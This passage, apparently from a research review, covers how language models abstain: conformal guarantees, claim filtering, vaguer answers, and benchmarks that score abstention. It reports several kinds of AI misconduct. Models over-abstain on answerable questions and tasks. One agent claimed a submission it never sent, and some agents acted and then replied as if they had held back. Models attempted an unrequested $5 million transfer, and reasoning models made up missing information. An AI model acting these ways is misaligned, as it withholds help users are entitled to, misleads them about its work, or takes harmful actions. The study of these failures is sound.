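The limit covers all questions, including those on which the model abstains. In the table, 9 of the 20 answers (45%) are wrong. The error rate among answers can be as high as the target divided by the coverage. With a 10% target, up to 20% of answers can be wrong at 50% coverage, and up to 50% at 20% coverage. A user who reads that errors are "at most 10%" would probably expect nine in ten answers to be right.

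Putting selective risk into the same formula doesn't solve this. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the measure of error can rise with the threshold, the method's expected loss can be close to the maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method by splitting the original proof into two parts. First, a measure that never rises makes the choice of threshold stable, meaning roughly that one more calibration question hardly changes the result. Second, this stability keeps the error under control. The method can therefore also work for other measures if the threshold is stable for some other reason.

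*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the 10% is also an average over possible calibration sets. A developer who happens to draw 99 easy questions will get a threshold that is too low. To be 95% sure that their threshold meets the target, the developer can use the binomial formula above, which allows 4 wrong answers out of 99 instead of 9.

### Conformal abstention in language models

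Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied this procedure to Google's Gemini Pro. Their confidence score assumes that if a model has learned an answer, it will give it repeatedly. For each question, they took the model's default answer, sampled ten more with some randomness, and asked the model how many of the ten agreed with the default. One version of the score is the count of matches. Another, called the expected match count, is an average of the possible counts, weighted by the probability the model gives to "1", "2" and so on. They compared both with the probability that the model assigned to its default answer.

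The experiments used two sets of questions. TriviaQA has mostly short factual answers. Temporal Sequences consists of puzzles about when someone could have gone somewhere, given where witnesses saw them during the day. The model's answers to these puzzles are often long. The table shows results with the largest calibration sets, of 3,200 questions for Temporal Sequences and 800 for TriviaQA. The last column gives the errors divided by the coverage.

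| Questions and target | Score | Abstained | Answered and wrong | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Expected match count | 33% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Answer probability | 61% | 3.8% | 10% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Match count | 100% | 0% | none given |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Expected match count | 65% | 7.1% | 20% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Answer probability | 54% | 6.2% | 14% |

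Every method met its target. The expected match count needed far fewer abstentions than answer probability on the long answers, but somewhat more on the short ones. On TriviaQA, about a fifth of the answers that passed the expected match count were still wrong. The simple match count led to no answers there, probably because it has only eleven possible values and even unanimous answers were wrong too often. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can't reveal an error the model makes with complete confidence.

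The guarantee also depends on who marks the answers. On Temporal Sequences, the model judged whether an answer matched the correct one, and a manual check of 100 cases found 4 mistakes. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues calculate that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one, so with a 5% target it could be as high as 10%.

### Bounding the errors among the answers given

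Later work returned to selective risk, which matters more to someone reading an answer. *COIN* (2025) and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) compute an upper confidence limit on the error rate among accepted answers, then choose the most permissive threshold that keeps that limit within the target. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) requires less computation, but its guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds only as the calibration set grows toward infinity.

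A limit on selective risk is much harder to meet. In the table of 99 questions, no threshold brings the error rate among answered questions near 10%, so the model would have to abstain on everything. Even a model that made no mistakes would have to answer 29 questions before a developer could be 95% sure its error rate was below 10%.

Some of this abstention is unavoidable. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a formula for the minimum. If a model would get a share *μ* of all questions wrong and the target for selective risk is *α*, it must abstain on at least

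(*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*)

of them. The minimum applies when every abstention falls on a question that the model would have got wrong. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model would get 33 wrong if it answered everything, so a 10% target requires at least 26 abstentions. The strictest policy in that example reached 10% by abstaining on 50. The other 24 abstentions don't show evasion, because the model's confidence couldn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones any better. Kotte's minimum therefore shows how much abstention any system would need, but abstention above it can come from a weak confidence score as well as from reluctance to answer.

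Kotte tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and found an average error rate of 44% on TriviaQA and 80% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. At those rates, a model must abstain on at least 38% of the questions in TriviaQA and 78% in Natural Questions to keep errors to 10% of the questions it answers. Stronger models make fewer errors, so their minimum is lower.

A single confidence threshold can also make a model decline questions it would have answered correctly, because it treats wrong answers and unanswerable questions as the same problem. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) found that confidence in an answer separated right answers from wrong ones but barely separated wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. Wagner added a second score for whether the question can be answered, which a small classifier computes from the model's internal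 activity. The targets were to answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and to keep the wrong-answer rate at or below 50%. With a model of 8 billion parameters, two thresholds met both targets while keeping 75% of the correct answers, compared with 31% for one confidence threshold.

However, the unanswerable questions in that test were easy to spot from their wording. On real Reddit questions, some with false premises, four of five models met a 15% limit on answering the faulty questions, but they did so by answering only 9% to 25% of the sound ones.

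#### A target error rate is not a measure of the stakes

A valid limit on selective risk can still conflict with Chow's rule, because the limit applies to the average error rate across answers, while Chow's rule applies to each answer. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and an error loses three, so that the answering threshold is 75%, and the developer limits selective risk to 10%. If a model is 99% sure of 80 questions and 60% sure of 20, it can answer all 100 with an expected error rate of 8.8%. This meets the limit, although each of the 20 doubtful answers loses 0.6 points on average. If the model is instead 85% sure of every question, it must abstain on all of them to meet the limit, although each answer would gain 0.4 points on average.

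### Removing doubtful claims

A model's confidence usually varies across the claims in a long answer. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split an answer into claims, score each one, and delete those that score below a threshold. They aim for all the remaining claims to be correct with a set probability, such as 90%.

To set the threshold, the developer finds the lowest level for each calibration prompt at which no false claim remains, either at that level or at any higher one. With 99 prompts and a 10% target, the developer sorts these 99 levels from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as the threshold. A new prompt then has at least a 90% chance of needing a level no higher than that.

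Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. The best score they could use in practice was how often a claim reappeared in five other answers to the same prompt. For short biographies, removing roughly half of the claims raised the share of answers without any false claim from about a quarter to about 80%. On Natural Questions, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 points, and on mathematics problems, removing about a tenth raised it by a similar amount. The results were unstable with so few prompts. When they repeatedly split the data in half to set and test the threshold, the share of correct answers varied with a standard deviation of about 9 points.

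Half a biography usually tells a reader more than "I don't know", but deleting claims can make the reply look evasive. In one of their examples, an answer states that Abraham Lincoln was born in Idaho and was the 16th US president. The filter removes the false birthplace and keeps the presidency. If the user had asked where Lincoln was born, the remaining text would be true but wouldn't answer the question.

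The filter can also remove an honest warning. Asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people of that name and noted that it was hard to give details without knowing which one the user meant. The filtered version described the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes. It was correct but left out the request for clarification. Telling the user that something is missing would help in both cases, but the guarantee doesn't require it.

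Deletion can also break an argument, since a step in a proof may depend on an earlier step that the filter removed. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) deals with this by requiring the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

### Making an answer vaguer

When an answer is too short to delete claims from, the model can make it less specific instead. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) describes this as "soft" abstention. The vaguer a statement is, the fewer possibilities it rules out, and full abstention is the extreme case because it rules out none.

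Their method samples 100 answers to a question and groups those that mean the same. It starts with the most common answer and adds the other groups in order of how close they are to it in meaning. If most samples date Brexit to 2020, for example, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 is more frequent. At each stage, another language model writes a statement that covers the answers so far. The method uses calibration questions to determine what share of the samples a statement must cover to reach the desired accuracy.

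Jiang and colleagues tested this with a small Llama model on SimpleQA's factual questions and on Natural Questions. Accuracy rose as the statements became vaguer, and on new questions it stayed within the guaranteed range. They also report that the small model was more accurate on SimpleQA than the much larger GPT-4o. But they had changed the marking to stop penalising vague answers, so the comparison doesn't show that the small model had more factual knowledge.

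Some of the vaguer answers are useful and some are nearly empty. In one test, a model trained on such rewrites received the claim that a man named Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994. At a moderate level of required confidence, it wrote that he was born in 1994, which rules out almost every year. At a higher level, it wrote that he was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate", which sounds informative but rules out almost nothing.

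#### When vagueness is evasive

Taking 100 samples of the model's answer helps to tell honest vagueness from evasion. If the samples scatter over many dates in 1994, the year is the most specific answer the model can support. If 95 of the 100 give May 8 and the model is usually right when its samples agree that closely, replying "in 1994" could be evasive in casual conversation, because May 8 is good enough for most purposes, though the vaguer reply could still be fair for a legal document.

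A vague answer can also mislead readers about why it is vague. A reader who learns only that someone was born "in 1994" may assume that the exact date is unknown or was left out as unnecessary. Adding "I'm not sure of the day" prevents this and shows the reader what to look up. Jiang and colleagues avoid such phrases because people interpret them differently and later processing steps handle them badly. That objection is reasonable for "probably" or "I guess", but less reasonable for a plain statement of which detail is missing.

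A vague answer that no longer helps with the question is worse than "I don't know", because the reader may take a while to notice that it is empty.

### What the guarantees leave open

All of these guarantees assume that new questions resemble the calibration questions, except those of methods that keep adjusting after deployment. Kotte tested what happens when they don't by setting thresholds on one dataset and applying them to another on which the model's overall error rate was above the target. The error rate on answered questions exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. A method that adjusted the threshold as results came in failed on the same 14. A monitor given the correct result for every question certified none of the 16, so it gave no false assurance, but few deployed systems get such complete feedback. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025)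 presents a method that works with partial feedback and without a fixed calibration set. Its bound on selective risk tightens as feedback accumulates, so it offers little protection at first.

An average can also hide large differences between kinds of question. If 80% of a model's answers are about common drugs and the rest are about rare ones, and it is wrong on 2% of the former and 42% of the latter, its overall error rate is 10%. The overall limit doesn't protect someone asking about a rare drug. The developer can calibrate separately for each kind of question, but then needs enough calibration questions for each and has to know in advance which kinds matter. Abstention rates can vary just as widely between groups of users.

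These limits also don't penalise abstention. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that rejecting every question achieves zero risk, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues make the same point about loss. Developers therefore look for the least abstention that meets the target, but meeting the target doesn't show that an abstention was warranted. In the example with 99 calibration questions, the model abstains on 79, 22 of which it would have answered correctly. The developer knows this only because the model answered every calibration question, which amounts to a forced-answer test.

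The cause of an abstention may even have nothing to do with the question. In step 5 above, the extra 1 makes a 5% target impossible to meet with fewer than 19 calibration questions, even if the model gets them all right. When Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues calibrated with 15 questions from Temporal Sequences at that target, the system abstained on every test question. With 20 calibration questions and the expected match count, it abstained on 36%. Gemini Pro was right on about 88% of these puzzles when it answered nearly all of them. If the system with 15 calibration questions had told users "I don't know", that would usually have been false, because it abstained only because the developer had collected too few questions.

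## Experiments with questions that should not be answered as asked

A forced-answer test shows whether a model would have been right, but only on questions that have a right answer. Researchers can also test models on questions where abstaining is the correct response, such as the dog owner's question about a dose, which leaves out the dog's weight.

### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench from 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions that they made or found in several ways. For a medical dataset, they deleted everything about the patient. For three sets of mathematics and science problems, they deleted all the text before the final question and kept the original problems for comparison. For current events, they compared the October and December 2024 versions of a dataset and labelled a question unanswerable if its answer had changed.

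A second language model judges whether each reply is an abstention. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Across 20 models, recall ranged from almost perfect on a set of known unknowns, such as future events, to almost zero on the medical questions. Model size made little difference, since Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had similar average recall.

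Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, with the ordinary models from which they were made. Surprisingly, recall was 24% lower on average in the reasoning versions, and it fell even on mathematics, where these models are strongest. The reasoning models often made up the missing information. Their written reasoning contained more expressions of doubt, but their final answers omitted them.

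The reward used in training is one likely cause. In a series of models released after each stage of training, abstention got worse after the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check. Such a reward favours guessing for the same reason that right-or-wrong grading does.

The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found the same pattern in open models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They told every model that information might be missing and to abstain if it was. The ordinary versions did better on the unanswerable questions than on the answerable ones, while the reasoning versions did worse. The reasoning versions usually identified the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning but carried on, so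 noticing that something is missing is not enough to make a model abstain.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave some of the questions to people. The 83 participants in the final analysis recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance and did better than every reasoning model. The comparison slightly favours the people because they had to choose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable" on every question, while the models wrote free replies.

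### Why each unanswerable question needs an answerable twin

A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would have perfect recall on the unanswerable questions. If half the questions were answerable, it would still score 50% overall. Evaluators can remove this credit by writing two versions of each item, one answerable and one not, and counting the pair only if the model handles both correctly. A model that always abstains or always answers then scores 0. A model that abstains at random with probability *p* passes at most *p*(1 − *p*) of the pairs, which is never more than 25%.

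The two questions in each pair also share a topic and nearly all their wording, so a model that declines to answer whenever a question contains a drug's name will treat both alike and fail the pair.

*EarthRecord* (2026), a test of AI agents that answer questions about satellite images, shows why tests of abstention also need answerable questions, although it doesn't strictly pair them with unanswerable ones. On questions with insufficient evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 abstained in 35 of 36 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 36. On questions that required recognising something in the images, Opus 5.5 abstained in 4% of runs and Astra in 39%. Astra had opened no images in 95% of those abstentions, so it can't have based them on what the images showed. Astra declined 25 of these questions in all three attempts, and Opus 5.5 got 12 of the 25 right every time. The evidence was available, though these results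 don't prove that Astra could have answered correctly.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that book travel, manage files or send messages through software tools. It uses 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has a complete, consistent version of a task and a version in which the researchers changed the instruction, the data or a tool so that the agent should stop. The eight kinds of fault include missing details, contradictory instructions, broken tools and warnings that the agent finds partway through, such as a legal hold on a file. An agent can abstain by declining, by asking a question or by doing the safe part of the task and flagging the rest.

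The two best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, each passed about 59% of the pairs. Gemini completed more of the sound tasks (about 90%, compared with 76% for Opus), while Opus abstained correctly on more of the faulty ones (79%, compared with 65% for Gemini).

Liu and colleagues then added a strict instruction to check every request for faults and never to guess:

| Model | Instruction | Sound tasks completed | Correct abstentions | Pairs passed |
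|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Original | 92% | 44% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Strict | 85% | 75% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Original | 76% | 79% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Strict | 56% | 93% | 51% |

The pairs show that the instruction helped Gemini 3 Flash, which had been too ready to act, but made Opus 4.7 worse overall. A test with only faulty tasks would have shown an improvement for both models.

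A measure from signal detection theory separates a model's readiness to abstain from its ability to tell when it should. If *H* is the share of faulty tasks on which the model abstains and *F* is the share of sound tasks on which it abstains, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A model that becomes more reluctant about everything raises both *H* and *F*, and *d′* can stay the same. That is roughly what happened to Opus 4.7, whose *d′* went from 1.73 to 1.77 while its abstentions on sound tasks rose from 19% to 41%. For Gemini 3 Flash, *d′* rose from 1.49 to 1.90, so the instruction also made it better at telling faulty tasks from sound ones.

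### When an agent does nothing and gives no reason

An agent can abstain in its actions, in its words or in both. Liu and colleagues checked the log of each run for the harmful action and had a judge read the final reply. Some tasks asked only for information, and on those the reply alone decided the result. The faulty tasks ended in four ways:

| Outcome | What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
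| Correct abstention | Held back and declined, asked or flagged the problem | 59.9% |
| Silent inaction | Held back, but the reply gave no sign of it | 17.8% |
| No abstention | Went ahead as if nothing were wrong | 19.7% |
| Abstention after the fact | Acted, then replied as though it had held back | 2.6% |

Silent inaction is the hardest of these to score. Suppose an agent books a flight correctly when the instructions are sound. In the faulty version, the traveller asks for both the same cabin class as before and a different one, and the agent stops without booking anything or mentioning the contradiction. Liu and colleagues multiply the score for the sound task by the score for the faulty one, so this pair scores 0 if silence counts as failure, 0.5 if it gets half credit and 1 if it gets full credit.

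The choice affects some models much more than others:

| Model | Silent inaction | Pairs passed, no credit | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.6% | 59.4% | 67.0% | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.9% | 59.1% | 61.6% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.2% | 52.6% | 59.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.3% | 40.1% | 51.4% | 62.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.6% | 33.5% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

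With half credit, the order of the 17 models barely changes (the rank correlation with the original order is 0.96, where 1 means an identical order). With full credit, the correlation drops to 0.81. Opus 4.7, which rarely stops silently, falls from second place to fifth, while Kimi K2.5 gains 24 points.

Liu and colleagues give a silent stop no credit because it leaves the user with nothing to act on. That seems too harsh in some cases, since an agent that leaves the traveller's booking alone gets the same score as one that cancels it and can't rebook. The right credit depends on how the harm from the action compares with the harm from a failure the user may not notice. A silent stop should get most of the credit if the alternative was an irreversible bank transfer, but very little if the user wrongly believes the agent has renewed their insurance.

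Full credit for doing nothing is harder to defend, because an agent may fail to act for reasons other than restraint. Kimi K2.5 completed only 64% of the sound tasks, the lowest rate of any model, so it probably got stuck on some of the faulty ones too. In one task, three models tried to transfer $5 million from a personal account and failed only because the account held less than $5,000.

Some "silent" replies may be false. In a disaster-relief task, the tool for checking supplies was missing. Gemini 3 Flash used no tools, then reported a submission number for a request it had never sent. Going by the log and the reply, this run would apparently count as silent inaction, and giving it full credit would reward an invented success. Publishing the action and the reply as separate results would avoid this and let readers decide how heavily to penalize each kind of error.

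### Noticing a fault and naming it

To give a useful explanation, a model must identify the right fault. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that must answer from documents supplied with the question. The paper's term for the correct behaviour is "selective refusal", which is abstention in the sense used here.

The researchers began with 100 questions that all the leading models they tested could answer from a single document. They then introduced six kinds of fault: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, and a request for an opinion or prediction that the facts can't support. One original question was when the East India Company took control of India. The altered version refers only to "the company", and the text now also mentions the Dutch East India Company.

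There are 176 types of edit, at three strengths. At the lowest strength the model should still answer, because the context resolves the problem. For instance, a question about a "bank" in a text on finance is not ambiguous. These cases test whether a model abstains too readily.

More than 30 models each had to answer a question or give a code for what was wrong with it. On questions about a single document, Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest score, giving the right code for 73% of the unanswerable ones. On a second set, where each question came with several documents, it scored 36%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47%. Extra reasoning changed Claude 4 Sonnet's result by less than one percentage point.

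Noticing a fault and naming it were separate skills. With single documents, GPT-4o missed only 4% of the cases where it should have abstained. But it also abstained on more than 60% of the questions it should have answered, and when it rightly abstained, it named the correct fault only 54% of the time. A score based only on detecting faults would have greatly overstated how well it could judge when and why to abstain.

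Models also used the code "missing information" for other faults. On average, they gave it to 82% of the questions with the wrong level of detail and named the fault correctly in only 8%. This may be partly because the categories overlap. If someone asks for the average income in a city and the text gives only two people's salaries, "missing information" is a fair description. The results for ambiguous questions are harder to excuse, because models answered half of those questions.

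#### Changing the names

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Worlds*, use a related design to decide when a model should abstain. Their method leaves the evidence intact and replaces the names in it. Suppose a user asks who runs the company P&G and supplies some documents. The method proceeds as follows:

1. Get the model's answer to the original question.
2. Make three copies of the question and documents, replacing real names with invented ones consistently throughout each copy.
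3. Get an answer for each copy and translate any invented names back.
4. Give the original answer if at least two of the three translated answers match it. Otherwise, abstain.

If the documents name the chief executive, the answer should change when the names do. If they don't, a model that was relying on memorized facts will have none about an invented company, so its answers will probably be inconsistent.

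With GPT-5.1, the method abstained on 70% of questions that could not be answered from the documents, compared with 5% with only a plain prompt. It abstained on 0.3% of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages. A rival method that rates whether the documents are sufficient did equally well on the first set but abstained on 14% of HotpotQA, so, as with paired tasks, only the second result distinguishes the two methods.

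When the copies disagree, the user learns only that the answer is unreliable, not whether the cause is a gap in the documents, a misleading passage or a mistake by the model.

### What makes an abstention useful

A useful abstention explains what would make the question answerable, or why nothing would, so the best reply depends on what is wrong with the question. The table shows possible replies to the dog owner.

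| Fault | Useful reply | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | "How much does she weigh?" | Weigh the dog |
| Ambiguous request | "Do you mean per dose or per day?" | Choose one |
| False premise | "Prednisone is a steroid, so it won't kill the bacteria." | Ask about a different drug |
| Conflicting evidence | "The label and the vet's note give different rates." | Call the vet |
| Broken tool | "The pharmacy's site is down, so I haven't ordered it." | Try again later |

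"I can't help with that" would count as an abstention in all five cases, but it wouldn't help the owner do any of these things. AbstentionBench scores it the same as the useful replies. RefusalBench also checks the type of fault, but a model can give the right code without identifying which fact is missing.

When a system declines to answer, a wrong explanation can do more harm than none. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), the unanswerable questions concern pages published after a cut-off date, so they have answers that the system lacks. When models had no documents to search, 32% of their replies denied the premise of the question. One round of searching reduced this to 14%. If the premise is true but recent, a user who is told it is false may stop looking, whereas "I have no information about this" would send them to a newer source.

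Asking for unnecessary information also wastes the user's time. Liu and colleagues describe a task with no faults in which the user had given the order number, but Opus 4.7 asked for a customer account number it didn't need. In a faulty task, by contrast, it named the missing tool and offered the user three ways to proceed.

The e-commerce company Shopify has tried using explanations in a working product. Its assistant has a coordinating model that passes shop owners' requests to smaller, specialised models. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained two of these specialists to return a reason whenever they abstain: the request is ambiguous, information is missing, the specialist lacks the ability or the request belongs elsewhere. The coordinator can then ask the shop owner a question or send the request to another specialist.

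The share of correct responses from the specialists rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. However, the same training also taught them when to abstain, and the measure counts a correct abstention as a success whether or not the coordinator uses the reason, so the gain doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. A direct test would compare two versions that abstain on the same requests, only one of which gives reasons, and count how many users get what they wanted.

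### Judges and disputed labels

Most of these tests use a language model to detect abstentions. In AbstentionBench, the judge was a small Llama model, which matched human labels on 88% of a sample. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5.4, which matched the majority label of three annotators on 196 of 200 replies. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 17 models tested, but there was no sign that it favoured OpenAI's models, and judge models from two other companies matched 92% to 97% of its verdicts.

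Both judges also see a label for whether the model was supposed to abstain, with a warning that the label may be wrong. The label could still bias them toward the expected verdict in borderline cases. The AbstentionBench judge's instructions accept a response that answers each possible meaning of an ambiguous question, while the other judge's instructions require the agent to tell the user about the problem before it acts.

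The labels can be wrong or disputable. Kirichenko and colleagues dropped one dataset of supposedly unanswerable questions after finding that many of them could be answered without the missing text. They also left out "what if" questions, because speculating may be a good response. They kept moral dilemmas with no generally accepted answer, for which abstention is labeled correct, although a user asking for advice might reasonably want a recommendation.

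People can also disagree about how much caution the stakes call for. In one faulty task, the user clearly tells the agent to permanently delete every file in a folder. The agent is labeled correct only if it declines or asks for confirmation. Asking is sensible because the deletion can't be undone, but a user who meant the instruction would find the question unnecessary. Annotators judged at least 94% of a sample of 100 pairs to be well designed, so there are probably few mistakes, but their agreement doesn't settle how cautious an agent should be.

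Muhamed and colleagues tried to avoid doubtful labels by keeping an edited question only if four language models all approved it. An expert then accepted 93% of a sample from the single-document set and 88% from the other. But requiring unanimous approval removes borderline cases, where people most need a model with good judgment. Muhamed and colleagues also acknowledge that deliberately introduced faults may not capture the messier ones in real documents.

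### When the question has an answer

The labels in these tests depend on the question and its evidence, not on what the model knows. That difference matters in an experiment that Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from research on the Arctic, each with four possible answers and the option "I abstain from answering". They also made a second version of each question, replacing the correct answer with another wrong one.

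Eight recent models abstained at very different rates. When the correct answer was available, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, with the largest rise, 11 points, for Astra. Language models wrote and checked the questions without expert review, so some labels may be wrong.

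Even so, the models seem to have often failed to notice that the correct answer was missing. The published figures imply that Terra chose the correct answer about 52% of the time when it was available. If Terra guessed at random whenever it didn't know, it knew about 36% of the answers. If it had noticed and abstained whenever one of those answers was missing, its abstention rate would have risen by about 36 percentage points, but it rose by 1.5. Picking the best of four options is easier than rejecting all four, which may explain part of the gap.

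Astra's abstentions are harder to judge. Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as false when the correct answer is among the options, but a model that doesn't know which option is correct has a good reason to abstain. When the correct answer was available and Astra chose an option, it was right about 92% of the time by the same calculation. It may have applied a strict threshold and declined only questions on which it was unsure, or it may have withheld many answers that it knew. Requiring it to answer the questions it declined would help to show which.

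## Experiments with factual questions: how to score an "I don't know"

Suppose three language models take a test of 100 factual questions, and each would get 60 right if it had to answer all of them. The first, the guesser, answers every question. The second, the calibrated model, abstains on 35 questions, most of which it would have got wrong. The third, the dodger, abstains on 72, about half of which it would have got right. Which model ranks first depends on how the evaluator scores an "I don't know".

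| | Guesser | Calibrated model | Dodger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 55 | 25 |
| Wrong | 40 | 10 | 3 |
| Abstained | 0 | 35 | 72 |
| Accuracy | **60%** | 55% | 25% |
| Net score | 20 | **45** | 22 |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 22% | **4%** |
| Score with a penalty of 9 per error | −300 | −35 | **−2** |

Bold type marks the best result on each measure. *Net score* is right answers minus wrong answers. The *hallucination rate* is wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and abstentions, which is 10 out of 45 for the calibrated model.

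The guesser ranks first on accuracy. The calibrated model ranks first on net score, but the guesser and the dodger are only two points apart on that measure, although they behave in opposite ways. The dodger ranks first on both the hallucination rate and the heavy-penalty score. A model that abstained on all 100 questions would do even better on those two measures, with a hallucination rate of 0% and a score of 0.

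The calibrated model scores highest of the three for any penalty between about 0.17 and 4.3 points per error. Above that the dodger leads, which isn't necessarily a fault in the scoring. With a penalty of 9, answering is worthwhile only above 90% confidence, and only 85% of the calibrated model's answers were right, so people who would lose that much from an error are better off with the dodger. But the calibrated model might have answered fewer questions if someone had told it the penalty. The score also doesn't show whether the dodger had good reason to abstain.

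### Asking again with abstention ruled out

A forced-answer test makes each model answer the questions it declined, which gives evidence of whether it knew the answers. The dodging model gets 35 of 72 right, while the calibrated model gets only 5 of 35.

The average can still hide questions that the dodger should have answered. It would have got 35 of the 72 withheld questions right, which is 49%, just below the 50% threshold that net score implies. Answering all 72 would have lowered its net score from 22 to 20, so abstaining was sensible if every withheld question was close to a coin toss. But the 72 may have consisted of 37 questions on which the dodger would get 30 right and 35 on which it would get 5 right. In that case, answering only the 37 would have matched the calibrated model's results and raised the dodger's net score to 45. Some of those 37 answers may have been near-certain,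 and withholding them would be the clearest case of over-abstention.

The evaluator can repeat each question that the model is forced to answer, say ten times, and count how often the model is right. However, the instruction to answer may change more than the model's willingness to do so. A reasoning model might also work longer on a question when it is told that it must answer.

GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA and had lower accuracy than o4-mini. In a second run, Kalai and colleagues tried something close to a forced-answer test, telling GPT-5-mini that only correct answers earn credit and that it should guess if unsure. It then answered nearly everything. Its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of the questions, and its wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. Assuming that its other answers stayed about the same, it got only about 9% of the newly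 answered questions right. Those guesses would lose points on average at any penalty above about 0.1 points per wrong answer, so most of its abstentions were well judged. With the same instruction, o4-mini got 20.2% right, which shows that its earlier lead in accuracy came from guessing more often rather than knowing more.

A model's abstention rate also varies between test runs. When Kalai and colleagues announced the earlier version of their paper in 2025, they reported 52% abstention and 22% accuracy for what appears to be the same model. The net score was almost the same in both runs, at −4 and −5 per 100 questions.

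### Stating the penalty in the question

SimpleQA records abstentions separately from errors. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a ChatGPT classifier compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI also estimates that about 3% of the dataset is faulty. These faults have little effect on accuracy but a large effect on scores that penalise errors heavily. If a model answered 100 questions correctly but the classifier marked 3 of the answers incorrect, a penalty of 9 points per error would cut its score from 100 to 70.

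Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA to test whether scoring affects the appeal of a simple way to reduce errors. The method has three steps:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers are consistent.
3. If they are, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

They tested this on four frontier models, first with the ordinary questions and then with an *open rubric*, which tells the model how the evaluator will score errors and abstentions. The first two columns below come from the ordinary questions, and the last comes from questions that stated a penalty equivalent to one point per error. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, so rounding may put them off by a percentage point.

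| Model | Right, without → with check | Wrong, without → with check | Score with stated penalty of 1, without → with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

For GPT-5, the check removed about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 7 right ones. Accuracy reflects only the lost right answers and fell from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who chose methods by accuracy would reject the check. With a stated penalty of 1, the check raises the score from 0.18 to 0.30, and the developer would keep it.

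The penalty alone is enough to reverse that choice. When Kalai and colleagues applied a penalty of 1 to the ordinary questions without telling the model, the check still raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty also raised GPT-5's score without the check, from 0.05 to 0.18.

When the question stated that errors carried no penalty, Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a method that picks the better of the two answers and never abstains. GPT-5 also improved slightly in this condition, going from 0.50 to 0.51. This suggests that two attempts are a little better than one, but it doesn't show that an evaluator can reward accuracy alone without discouraging abstention.

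The models answered far too often when the stated penalty was higher. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. Fewer than 75% of their answers were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence, but the scores don't show whether the models overestimated their chances of being right or estimated them reasonably and made too little use of the stated penalty.

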